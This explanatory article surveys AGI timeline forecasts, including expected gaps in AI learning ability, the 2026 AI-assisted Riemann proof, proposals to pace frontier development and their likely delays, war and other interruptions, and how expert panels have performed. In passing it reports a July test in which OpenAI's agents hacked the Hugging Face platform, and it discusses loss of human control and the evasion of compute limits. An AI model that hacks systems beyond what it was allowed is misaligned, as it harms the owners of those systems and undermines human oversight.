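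He doesn't seem to have changed course since. In July 2026 he said SSI focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Nvidia has put billions of dollars into SSI, which expects to increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

Models that learn inefficiently would struggle with tasks that have few examples, which would delay AGI. The internet supplied enormous amounts of text, but it has no comparable collection of recordings of people using office software. Patel quotes the start-up Mechanize, which likens this to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. Trial and error can replace examples, but it may take a lot of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's early reasoning models that matching the benefit of one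 GPT generation would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. If compute for reinforcement learning grew fourfold a year, that increase would take ten years. Faster progress in 2026 suggests Ord's estimate was too pessimistic, at least for programming, where a computer can check the answers.

Greenblatt expects developers to get around the problem because a skill that one copy learns at great expense is then available to every copy. He also compares training runs with the human brain, which does perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. In mid-2025 he expected runs of 10^27 operations soon, more than 3,000 times as many. If these figures are right, a model that learned as efficiently as a person would be vastly superhuman on hardware that companies already have.

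A breakthrough of this kind might therefore depend little on the growth of computing power. Sutskever points out that each experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed no more than 64 of 2017's chips. A chip shortage in 2029 would slow the scaling of known methods much more than the search for a new one. That search is hard to forecast because it could succeed next year or take until the 2040s. Sutskever adds that it could be even harder if neurons compute more than scientists now believe.

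### Long work without supervision

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that a company should be able to treat an agent like an employee or an intern, but that nobody did because agents weren't intelligent enough, handled images and computer screens poorly, and couldn't remember what people told them. He called these problems "tractable" but expected them to take about a decade to work through. He said this estimate was an intuition based on some 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

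Sutskever told Patel that long tasks are hard to learn because, in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it submits an answer and learns nothing until that answer is graded. Two hours of office work might yield one grade, which makes it hard to tell which step went wrong. People get feedback along the way, as when a chess player loses a piece and knows at once, without finishing the game, that the last move was bad. A value function gives a model a similar estimate of how well it is doing partway through a task. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, though he thinks models could learn the same things more slowly without it.

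Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within weeks. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and that agents wrote about 80% of it in December. He complained that the agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, didn't ask when they were confused, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) reports that in February he described an agent that took 30 minutes to build a video-analysis dashboard that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, and that the agent still needed a person's judgement and taste.

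By October 2026 he was writing about projects that used to take the most experienced specialists years and now took weeks. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes his view that a "small sliver" of professionals are seeing progress accelerate sharply while most see only a modest gain. His ten-year forecast was partly about how long it would take to make agents useful, and for programming that took about two months. He had also listed memory and judgement among the flaws, and those problems remain.

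Patel proposed testing long office work by having an AI do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including chasing missing receipts by email and asking about doubtful expenses. He gave even odds for 2028. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, OpenAI advertised in September 2026 that Astra could fill out tax returns and that it did in under three minutes a job search that would take a person five hours. Filling out the form is the easy part of Patel's test, since most of the week goes on finding out what belongs in it. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours.

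Greenblatt's 2025 forecast for Redwood Research suggests that AI could fully automate AI research before 2034 without a breakthrough. He wrote that most futures in which this happens before 2028 involve "some reasonably large trend-breaking breakthrough". Without one, he expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, reaching month-long tasks at 80% reliability in mid-2029. He thought that automating all research engineering would probably take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research another three to eighteen months, which puts full automation between late 2031 and early 2033.

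Progress since then has been faster than that path. Greenblatt's figures imply that the best model's 80% horizon should have been about 75 minutes in May 2026, but METR measured 186 minutes for Mythos. METR's switch to new tasks explains some of the difference. The rest came without any obvious new ability, which supports the view that known methods could still improve models a good deal.

### Sight, touch and physical action

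LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his part in developing neural networks, has the most fundamental objection. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end, and he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models". He repeated his view in a Paris talk on 16 September 2026, described in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Language models learn to predict the next word, while his alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), builds an internal representation of its surroundings and tries to predict how they will change.

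Yann LeCun's main argument concerns data. A typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. Yet a four-year-old has received more raw data than that through sight and touch, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. If LeCun is right, text is too small a source. The supply is also running out, and Epoch AI estimated that developers could use up the good public text between 2026 and 2032.

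Sutskever draws nearly the opposite lesson from children. A five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little data, with little variety, yet Sutskever believes that at that age he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. He attributes such skills to evolution or to a better way of learning, and large amounts of video alone wouldn't give a model either. Karpathy is wary of copying animals at all, because evolution has built much of their skill into them, such as a zebra's ability to run within minutes of birth.

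Robots show that current methods lack something. With little practice, a person can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so Patel argues that the machines are good enough and the software isn't. But to teach a robot to fold laundry on its own, companies have to collect recordings from a thousand homes.

LeCun and Sutskever both lead companies that will be worth much more if the large labs have overlooked something. That is no reason to dismiss their views, but those views deserve as much caution as the optimism of executives who sell language models.

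### Which tests of AGI need these abilities

A missing ability delays AGI only if the test requires it. The table gives a rough judgement for the tests that forecasters use most.

| Ability | Automated Coder, or 99% of AI research | TED-AI | LEAP | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Hardly, since a lab can retrain its own models | For many jobs | For many jobs, and cheaply | No |
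| Learning from few examples | Perhaps, for new research ideas | Where data are scarce | Where data are scarce, and cheaply | Hardly |
| Long unsupervised work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Physical action | No | No | No | Yes, to assemble the model car |

LeCun's argument about the physical world therefore casts far more doubt on the Metaculus date than on the other dates, unless he is also right that AI can't reason well about anything without understanding the physical world. His argument also applies to Hassabis's January test, which included physical skill.

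Patel's macrophage example shows a difference between TED-AI and LEAP. The TED-AI working test gives the AI three months to prepare, which is enough time for a lot of special training, but LEAP limits the cost. An AI that needed separate training for every laboratory could pass the TED-AI test and fail LEAP's for years.

### Do more obstacles lie behind these?

AI has already overcome several supposed limits. Patel's examples are general understanding, learning from a few examples in a prompt, and reasoning. He says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It didn't, so he concluded that jobs involve more than he had realised. He expects the same pattern in 2030, with great progress on continual learning but another gap that has become obvious.

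An optimist can use the same history to argue that gaps close quickly once researchers work on them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his March 2025 forecast that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: initial training on text, reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and better software around the model. All four were still working in October 2026, and his figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of the year were too low.

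Revenue is one way to measure how much ordinary work AI still can't do. Patel argued in December 2025 that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI that matched knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions, and that the labs' revenue was about 10,000 times too small. The leading developers now earn about $100 billion a year. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, that is 300 times as much. Revenue would reach that level in early 2032 if it tripled every year, and in spring 2030 if it kept growing at this year's rate of 5.5-fold. Chip supply will probably prevent the faster growth. Still, Patel expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, and tripling would bring it to $300 billion by the end of 2027, so AI is becoming useful sooner than he thought.

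Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, argued for the longest delay in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published by Epoch AI in 2025. He expected the full automation of remote work to take about two decades. He argued that AI gained each broad new ability only after an enormous increase in compute, and that the world can manage few more increases of that size. He also doubted that automated researchers could make up for the shortage, because they would need chips for their experiments. The expected slowdown in chip supply around 2029 supports his argument about compute, but coding agents became useful in late 2025 without an increase on that scale, which counts against it.

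### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that had gone unproved for 167 years. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked with an internal version of Claude and that the proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. Independent groups confirmed it the next day. AI had helped solve hundreds of other long-standing problems since September.

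Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. By the final stages Claude was far ahead of him, and he does not yet understand the whole proof.

This is strong evidence against LeCun's claim, reported by Xataka, that language models have giant memories and don't invent new solutions. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics or an unsuspected connection between fields. LeCun gave his talks in July and September, before the proof.

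It is still unclear how new the proof's ideas are. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, mostly combined ideas people had already toyed with. At first glance the full proof struck him as very different, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). On the day Alpöge announced his result, another mathematician revealed a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Experts are still checking it. If it holds up, one person was also able to find the necessary ideas without AI. Either way, AI produced an argument that generations of specialists had failed to find, and much human research also consists of combining known ideas.

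The proof shows much less about the other supposed gaps. Lean reports every faulty step, so an AI can try again until the step passes. Six weeks of work under those conditions doesn't show that the AI could work for six weeks without such a checker. METR's November results fit this distinction, since models did worse at work that calls for judgement than at coding. Alpöge chose the problem and the general direction, and Claude didn't have to learn an employer's preferences. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of AI that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

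When Greg Brockman announced an "AGI era" in September, he relied partly on AI's solutions to century-old mathematical problems. But OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to Formosa Deportiva, and very little of that work can be verified with a formal proof checker.

The mathematical result bears most directly on Patel's doubt that an AI that can't learn as a child does could discover how to build one that can. An AI without that ability has now solved a problem that people had worked on for longer than they have worked on AI. The comparison is imperfect, because a new learning method has to be tested in training runs that take chips and time and often give ambiguous results. In Epoch AI's test, two models failed to match a training method that people had recently developed, which suggests that the skill hasn't yet carried over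 to AI research.

### How far the date would move

The people who think something is missing disagree widely about how long it will take to find.

| Who | What AI has to do | When they made the forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| An *AI 2027* writer | Learn on the job like a person | June 2025 | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Learn on the job like a person | June 2025 | 50% by 2032 |
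| Dwarkesh Patel | Learn continually at a human level | December 2025 | About 2031 to 2036 |
| Karpathy | Work like an employee or intern | October 2025 | About 2035 |
| Sutskever | Learn as well as a person | November 2025 | Late 2030 to 2045 |
| Erdil | Automate all remote work | 2025 | About 2045 |

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2034 if known methods are enough. The overall chance also depends on how likely it is that AGI needs an ability that today's methods lack, and on how likely researchers are to find that ability in time. This assumes that finding it leaves no further delay.

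| Chance that AGI needs the missing ability | 25% chance of finding it in time | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| 100% | 18% | 35% | 53% |

Someone who is unsure on both points gets a 53% chance of AGI by 2034, so the median stays just inside the window. Patel is sure that AI needs to learn on the job, and his dates imply roughly even odds of success by 2034, which lowers the chance of AGI to 35%. If probability is spread evenly over Sutskever's range, the chance of success by then is only about 27%, and the chance of AGI falls below 20%.

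For a test that covers only AI research, the top row seems the most reasonable, because a lab can retrain its own models and AI has found new ideas where a computer can check them. For tests that cover every office job, the middle row is easier to defend. The first release of a model that keeps learning after training will provide the best evidence for choosing a column.

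## What if governments, war or a crisis interrupt development?

Most forecasts of AGI in the early 2030s leave out interruptions, so AGI will probably come later than the forecast dates. How much later depends on how likely an interruption is, how long it lasts and whether it starts before AGI arrives.

### Which forecasts leave interruptions out

Since 16 August 2026, all the AI Futures Project's forecast dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its members thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Before then, they had not settled whether their forecasts should allow for slowdowns, so readers can't tell how much delay, if any, their earlier medians include.

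| Forecast | Does the date allow for interruptions? |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, since August 2026 | No |
| Kwa | No, he excludes deliberate slowing |
| Todd | No, his odds assume no major pause |
| Metaculus | Yes, as far as its users think of them, because they forecast the actual date |
| LEAP | Yes, for the same reason |
| Amodei, Hassabis, Legg | They rarely say |

The Metaculus median of 2033 and the AI Futures Project date of 2029 are therefore forecasts of different things. Some of the gap may exist because Metaculus users allow for laws and wars that could delay development, but the two forecasts also use different tests for AGI.

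### From conditional odds to actual odds

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and a 70% chance by the end of 2034 if nothing interrupts development, but also sees a 30% risk of a three-year pause starting before the end of 2031. With the pause, the chance by the end of 2034 would be 50%, the same as the chance by the end of 2031 without it. The overall chance by the end of 2034 is then 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50%, or 64%.

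The pause lowers the chance by only six points because AGI would often still arrive by 2034 despite a three-year delay. A 40% risk of a halt that lasts beyond 2034 would lower it much more, to 0.6 × 70%, or 42%, and move the median past 2034. This assumes that the halt starts before AGI has any chance of arriving. If it started in 2029, and AGI had a 20% chance of arriving before then, the chance of AGI by 2034 would be 50%.

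The risk of a halt is also probably higher in futures where AI progresses quickly, because fast progress frightens people. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* traces Amodei's call for a slowdown to AI's faster self-improvement and to a test in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the Hugging Face platform. Suppose the 40% risk is an average of a 50% risk in futures where AGI would otherwise have arrived by 2034 and a risk of about 17% in the others. The chance of AGI by 2034 then falls to 35%, though the overall risk of a halt is the same.

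A pause can also delay development by less than its full length. In Kwa's worked example, compute accounts for a little over a third of the growth in effective compute. If a three-year pause stopped all work on methods but companies kept installing chips, they could use the extra chips once it ended, and the delay would be closer to two years than three.

### What the proposals would do to the date

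In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now. The tools would delay AGI only once a government used them.

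Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, admit outside evaluators, limit the use of AI to improve AI, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The limit on self-improvement is the easiest to convert into a length of delay. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) multiplies the 14 days by six generations of models and gets 84 days. Häggström chose six as a deliberately optimistic assumption about how many generations remain before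 people lose control, and he thinks the true number may well be far smaller. With waits of 60 to 90 days, the same calculation gives 12 to 18 months.

That is an upper limit for six generations, because it assumes that research stops during each wait. In practice, researchers would keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make AI progress 2.1 times as fast as normal and the previous one 1.5 times, the speeds calculated earlier for uplifts of 12 and 4. Each 90-day wait would then delay progress by about 26 days, and six waits would delay it by about five months. Six 60-day waits would delay it by a little over three months.

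The safety thresholds could cause a far longer delay, but nobody can estimate its length without knowing what the thresholds are and how hard they are to meet.

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four stricter options. The group thinks the US government could impose a basic version with little preparation. It would begin with a temporary pause, enforced by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Another option is to let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research. If the gain from AI doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimates for coding, a nine-month lag divides it by about 3.5. An uplift of 12 becomes about 4, and overall progress slows from about 2.1 times the normal rate to 1.5 times. If four to five years of progress at the normal rate remain as of January 2027,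 the rule would delay the automation of AI research by nine to twelve months. With Kwa's lower uplift of 2.5, the delay would be six to eight months. As the group says, the rule has the largest effect where AI is speeding up research most.

Alternatively, the government could reserve 70% of each company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. The safety results would be published so that competitors would share any gains in capability. The group assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. If a company would otherwise use half its compute to make AI more capable (an invented figure), the effective share would fall fivefold, to 10%. The group's illustrative figure for the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed is 1.5 years. By a rough calculation, the cut would stretch this to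 between 2.5 and 3 years if the company's total compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

The group's last option is to limit the risk each company may take, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company with strong evidence of safety could go faster than one without, so this rule would not set a fixed delay.

The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly and check each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Under the deal, companies publish their research, several countries reach similar levels of AI ability, and each side can destroy the other's new chips if the agreement collapses.

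Plan A would delay AGI much less than superintelligence. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, development pauses at TED-AI in the mid-2030s, about five years after TED-AI would probably arrive without the deal. The writers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If it delayed AGI until just after 2034, that chance would lower the hypothetical forecaster's 70% to between 56% and 67%.

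| Proposal | Rough delay to AGI if adopted |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None until a government uses the tools |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | One to three months |
| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | Three to 18 months |
| Only models at least nine months old for AI research | Six to 12 months |
| 95% of compute for customers and published safety research | One to one and a half years |
| Plan A | About five years |

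The estimates for the waits and the nine-month rule assume that AI's help stays constant. If it grows quickly, the same rules would cause longer delays.

### Would anyone adopt them?

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, answered Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September with "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they can slow down whenever they like without new regulation or an antitrust exemption. He also argues that liability for damage their products cause already gives them a reason to be careful. He thinks China is very unlikely to join an agreement, and that companies which demand regulation before they slow down are seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

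The employees answer that competition stops each company from slowing down alone. Sacks is right that the two leading companies could stop, but that would delay AGI only until others caught up and passed them. Google is closer behind than the best Chinese models, which trail by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though the real gap may be larger. Häggström accepts that a company acting alone would delay AGI only a little, but thinks it should act anyway.

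The American Conservative adds that heavy regulation would burden start-ups more than established companies. It also objects that METR, a likely evaluator, has links to Anthropic through a funder whose co-founder now works there. In November, however, METR concluded that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI points out that Anthropic's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, which would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write risk-report rules that a determined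 company couldn't get around. If these critics are right, the plan would delay AGI by less than the table suggests.

Plan A's critics worry about cheating. One commenter expects researchers to find a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, so limits on large data centres would not stop it. Plan A's writers reply that the plan also slows research into methods. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the labs would have had that much three and a half years before the deal, though a secret project would have newer methods.

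Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are not sure that pacing AI development would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues suggest that governments first decide at what point automated research becomes dangerous. Companies would be pushed to move resources to safer work only after AI passed that point, so the date of AGI would not change before then.

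Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Republicans have followed him. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump can veto their bills. The most drastic bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Outside Congress, a White House accord has endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

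Light measures that delay development by months therefore look more likely before 2029 than a deal that delays it by years. A serious accident could change that quickly. Companies might also slow down for their own reasons. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, as saying that alignment, or making AI reliably do what people want, could become the limit on scaling.

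### War over Taiwan and other shocks

Taiwan's TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, so a war there would hurt AI development more than almost any other shock. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argue that a Chinese invasion could cause this damage even without a wider war, because the resulting sanctions would shut down most of the world's AI chip production. They also think progress towards AGI makes war more likely. A country that saw a rival about to build AGI might fear for its exports, its army and its standing, and attack while it still could.

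If war broke out, existing chips would keep working. In Kwa's worked example, AI research reaches 99% automation at the start of 2032. The table shows how that date would change if the leading developers' compute stopped growing when the war began.

| Chip supply stops | Methods keep improving 5-fold a year | Methods improve half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | Spring 2034 | 2040 |
| January 2030 | Early 2033 | Spring 2036 |

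The second column of dates is more realistic, because researchers need chips to test new methods. Developers could offset part of the shortage by taking chips from other uses, and factories elsewhere would replace some of the lost output. But old chips would wear out, and governments at war might claim many of the rest. AGI would come later than these dates, so a war in 2028 would probably push it well past 2034. A war in 2030 might come too late to delay it if AI research is automated sooner than Kwa expects.

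A depression would affect AI development mainly by cutting spending on chips, as would the fall in AI investment considered earlier. A severe pandemic could close factories and building sites, though most AI research could continue from home. Either could slow development by a year or two without stopping it.

### Multiplying the chances

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, tried to include all these risks in one forecast. Their test, which is much harder than TED-AI, requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They list ten steps, estimate the chance of each if the earlier ones succeed, and multiply these chances to get 0.4%. Five of the steps require that no interruption delays AGI past 2043.

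| Interruption | Chance of avoiding it | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | Cheap machines that can think will frighten people about their jobs, and governments will act |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | An expensive superintelligence might itself advise people to slow down |
| War | 70% | China may invade Taiwan, and AGI makes wars likelier |
| Pandemic | 90% | Natural pandemics become less likely and engineered ones more likely |
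| Depression | 95% | The chance of one in 20 years is about 10%, and half would delay AGI past 2043 |

Together, these estimates give a 38% chance of avoiding every interruption. The combined chance of the other five steps is only 1.1%, mainly because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see a 16% chance that AI will become cheap enough to run. Most of their pessimism concerns technology and cost, so their overall estimate of 0.4% has little bearing on forecasts of cognitive AGI between 2029 and 2034.

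One objection is that the steps are correlated. For example, if AI becomes very capable, investors will build chip factories faster. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. They assume much faster factory building, and a higher risk of war and regulation, than they would otherwise expect. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low answer.

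Their reply is mathematically correct, but it works only if the numbers are conditional. Suppose the 70% chance that war doesn't stop AGI is an estimate for the world in general, and every war that would stop AGI happens in a future where regulation has already stopped it. The chance of avoiding both is then 70%, not 49%, and the chance of avoiding all five interruptions rises from 38% to 54%. Conditional estimates are hard to make here because they require imagining a world in which seven unlikely things have already happened and then judging the eighth.

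Critics also argued that the method ignores how success in one area can make up for failure in another, as when very efficient software makes expensive chips matter less. They compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring each number to be above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of 1 in 2. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny making this mistake, and they do combine the uncertainty about software and hardware when estimating running costs. The criticism is weaker for interruptions, because good software can't make up for a ban.

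The invented forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance by the end of 2034 if nothing interrupts development, and the five interruption figures lower that forecast. If the risks are spread evenly over the 20 years from 2023 to 2043, the chance of avoiding them for the eight years to the end of 2034 is about 68%, and the forecast falls to 47%. If they are concentrated in the last years before AGI, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect for war and regulation, the full 20-year chance of 38% applies, and the forecast falls to about 26%. Their estimates for regulation and war affect that result most. Three years after those estimates, Congress has not passed a law that slows AI development.

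## Why do expert panels say 2050, and whose forecasts have done better?

Expert panels say 2050 partly because of the question's wording, but mostly because their members seem to expect AI to improve more slowly than it has in recent years. On questions already settled, the panels usually predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasters who extended recent trends came closer, and company leaders predicted dates that were too early, often by months. This record is only weak evidence for earlier AGI dates, because people who disagree about AGI often make similar forecasts for the next year.

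### What the LEAP panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the three-year LEAP project in June 2025. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes a panel of 339 experts and a smaller group of superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. Most of the superforecasters earned the title in a tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored in the early 2010s, and the rest on the forecasting website Good Judgment Open. Fewer than half of the experts come from computer science or industry. Of the 277 who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) in late summer 2025, 63 were computer scientists, 57 came from industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks.

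The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the eighth wave of its survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates assume AGI arrives this century, but both groups gave a 20% chance that it won't. The table's figures for the experts include that chance.

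| AGI by | Chance if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the experts' overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only around 2058. If the first 25% is spread evenly over the years to 2039, the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 is about 13%. Both estimates are rough because they combine median answers to separate questions.

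LEAP's test explains part of the gap between the experts' dates and the modellers'. The experts' dates include the time panelists take to be convinced, and the AI may cost at most five times as much as human labour. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a system that costs fifty times as much as a person would meet that limit in about two years. Even if the cost limit and slow agreement together added seven years, removing them would move the experts' date only from 2050 to 2043. LEAP's test is otherwise easier than TED-AI, because it asks for the level of a 90th-percentile professional rather than the best experts.

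The rest of the gap seems to come from expectations about progress. In the same wave, experts expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. That is a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR originally reported. Yet their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Reaching eight hours from 3.4 takes only 1.2 doublings, so each doubling would have to take two and a half years or more. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown. Some panelists may have doubted that METR could measure such long tasks. Otherwise, the experts were forecasting that a steady trend would slow sharply within a year.

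METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

The institute also asked panelists what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the wave does not include their answers.

### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, the forecast date was 2060 when the question was about tasks and 2164 when it was about occupations. In 2023, the dates were 2047 and 2116, which are 13 and 48 years earlier. The gap between the two wordings narrowed from 104 years to 69, but it was still larger than either change.

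The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers gave AGI a 90%, 20% and 10% chance of arriving by 2040, the mean would be 40% and the median 20%, and there are good arguments for using either.

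LEAP's wording was also a problem. In the first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists which scenario the future would match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario to choose, and the three descriptions may have led all panelists to expect more progress.

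One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panelists had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author defended the question as one of many, but agreed that the report should have mentioned the "best match" wording alongside the results.

The post's other objection led to a correction. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, and published the average answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who forecasts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist could expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid" while being almost certain that rapid progress won't happen. After the blogger titotal, who had also criticised the model behind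 *AI 2027*, took up the argument, the institute rewrote the result in December 2025. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement.

The 2026 question about AGI avoids this error because it asks directly for a probability and a year. But it uses only one wording, and nobody knows how much another would change the date. An earlier survey by the institute shows how large the effect of wording can be. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave the odds of events such as a lightning strike for comparison.

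### How the panels' forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. When it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. Four of those were about AI. Three concerned benchmark scores, and the fourth was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and AI experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

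Superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of more than thirty. Across all subjects, they were about as accurate as the experts.

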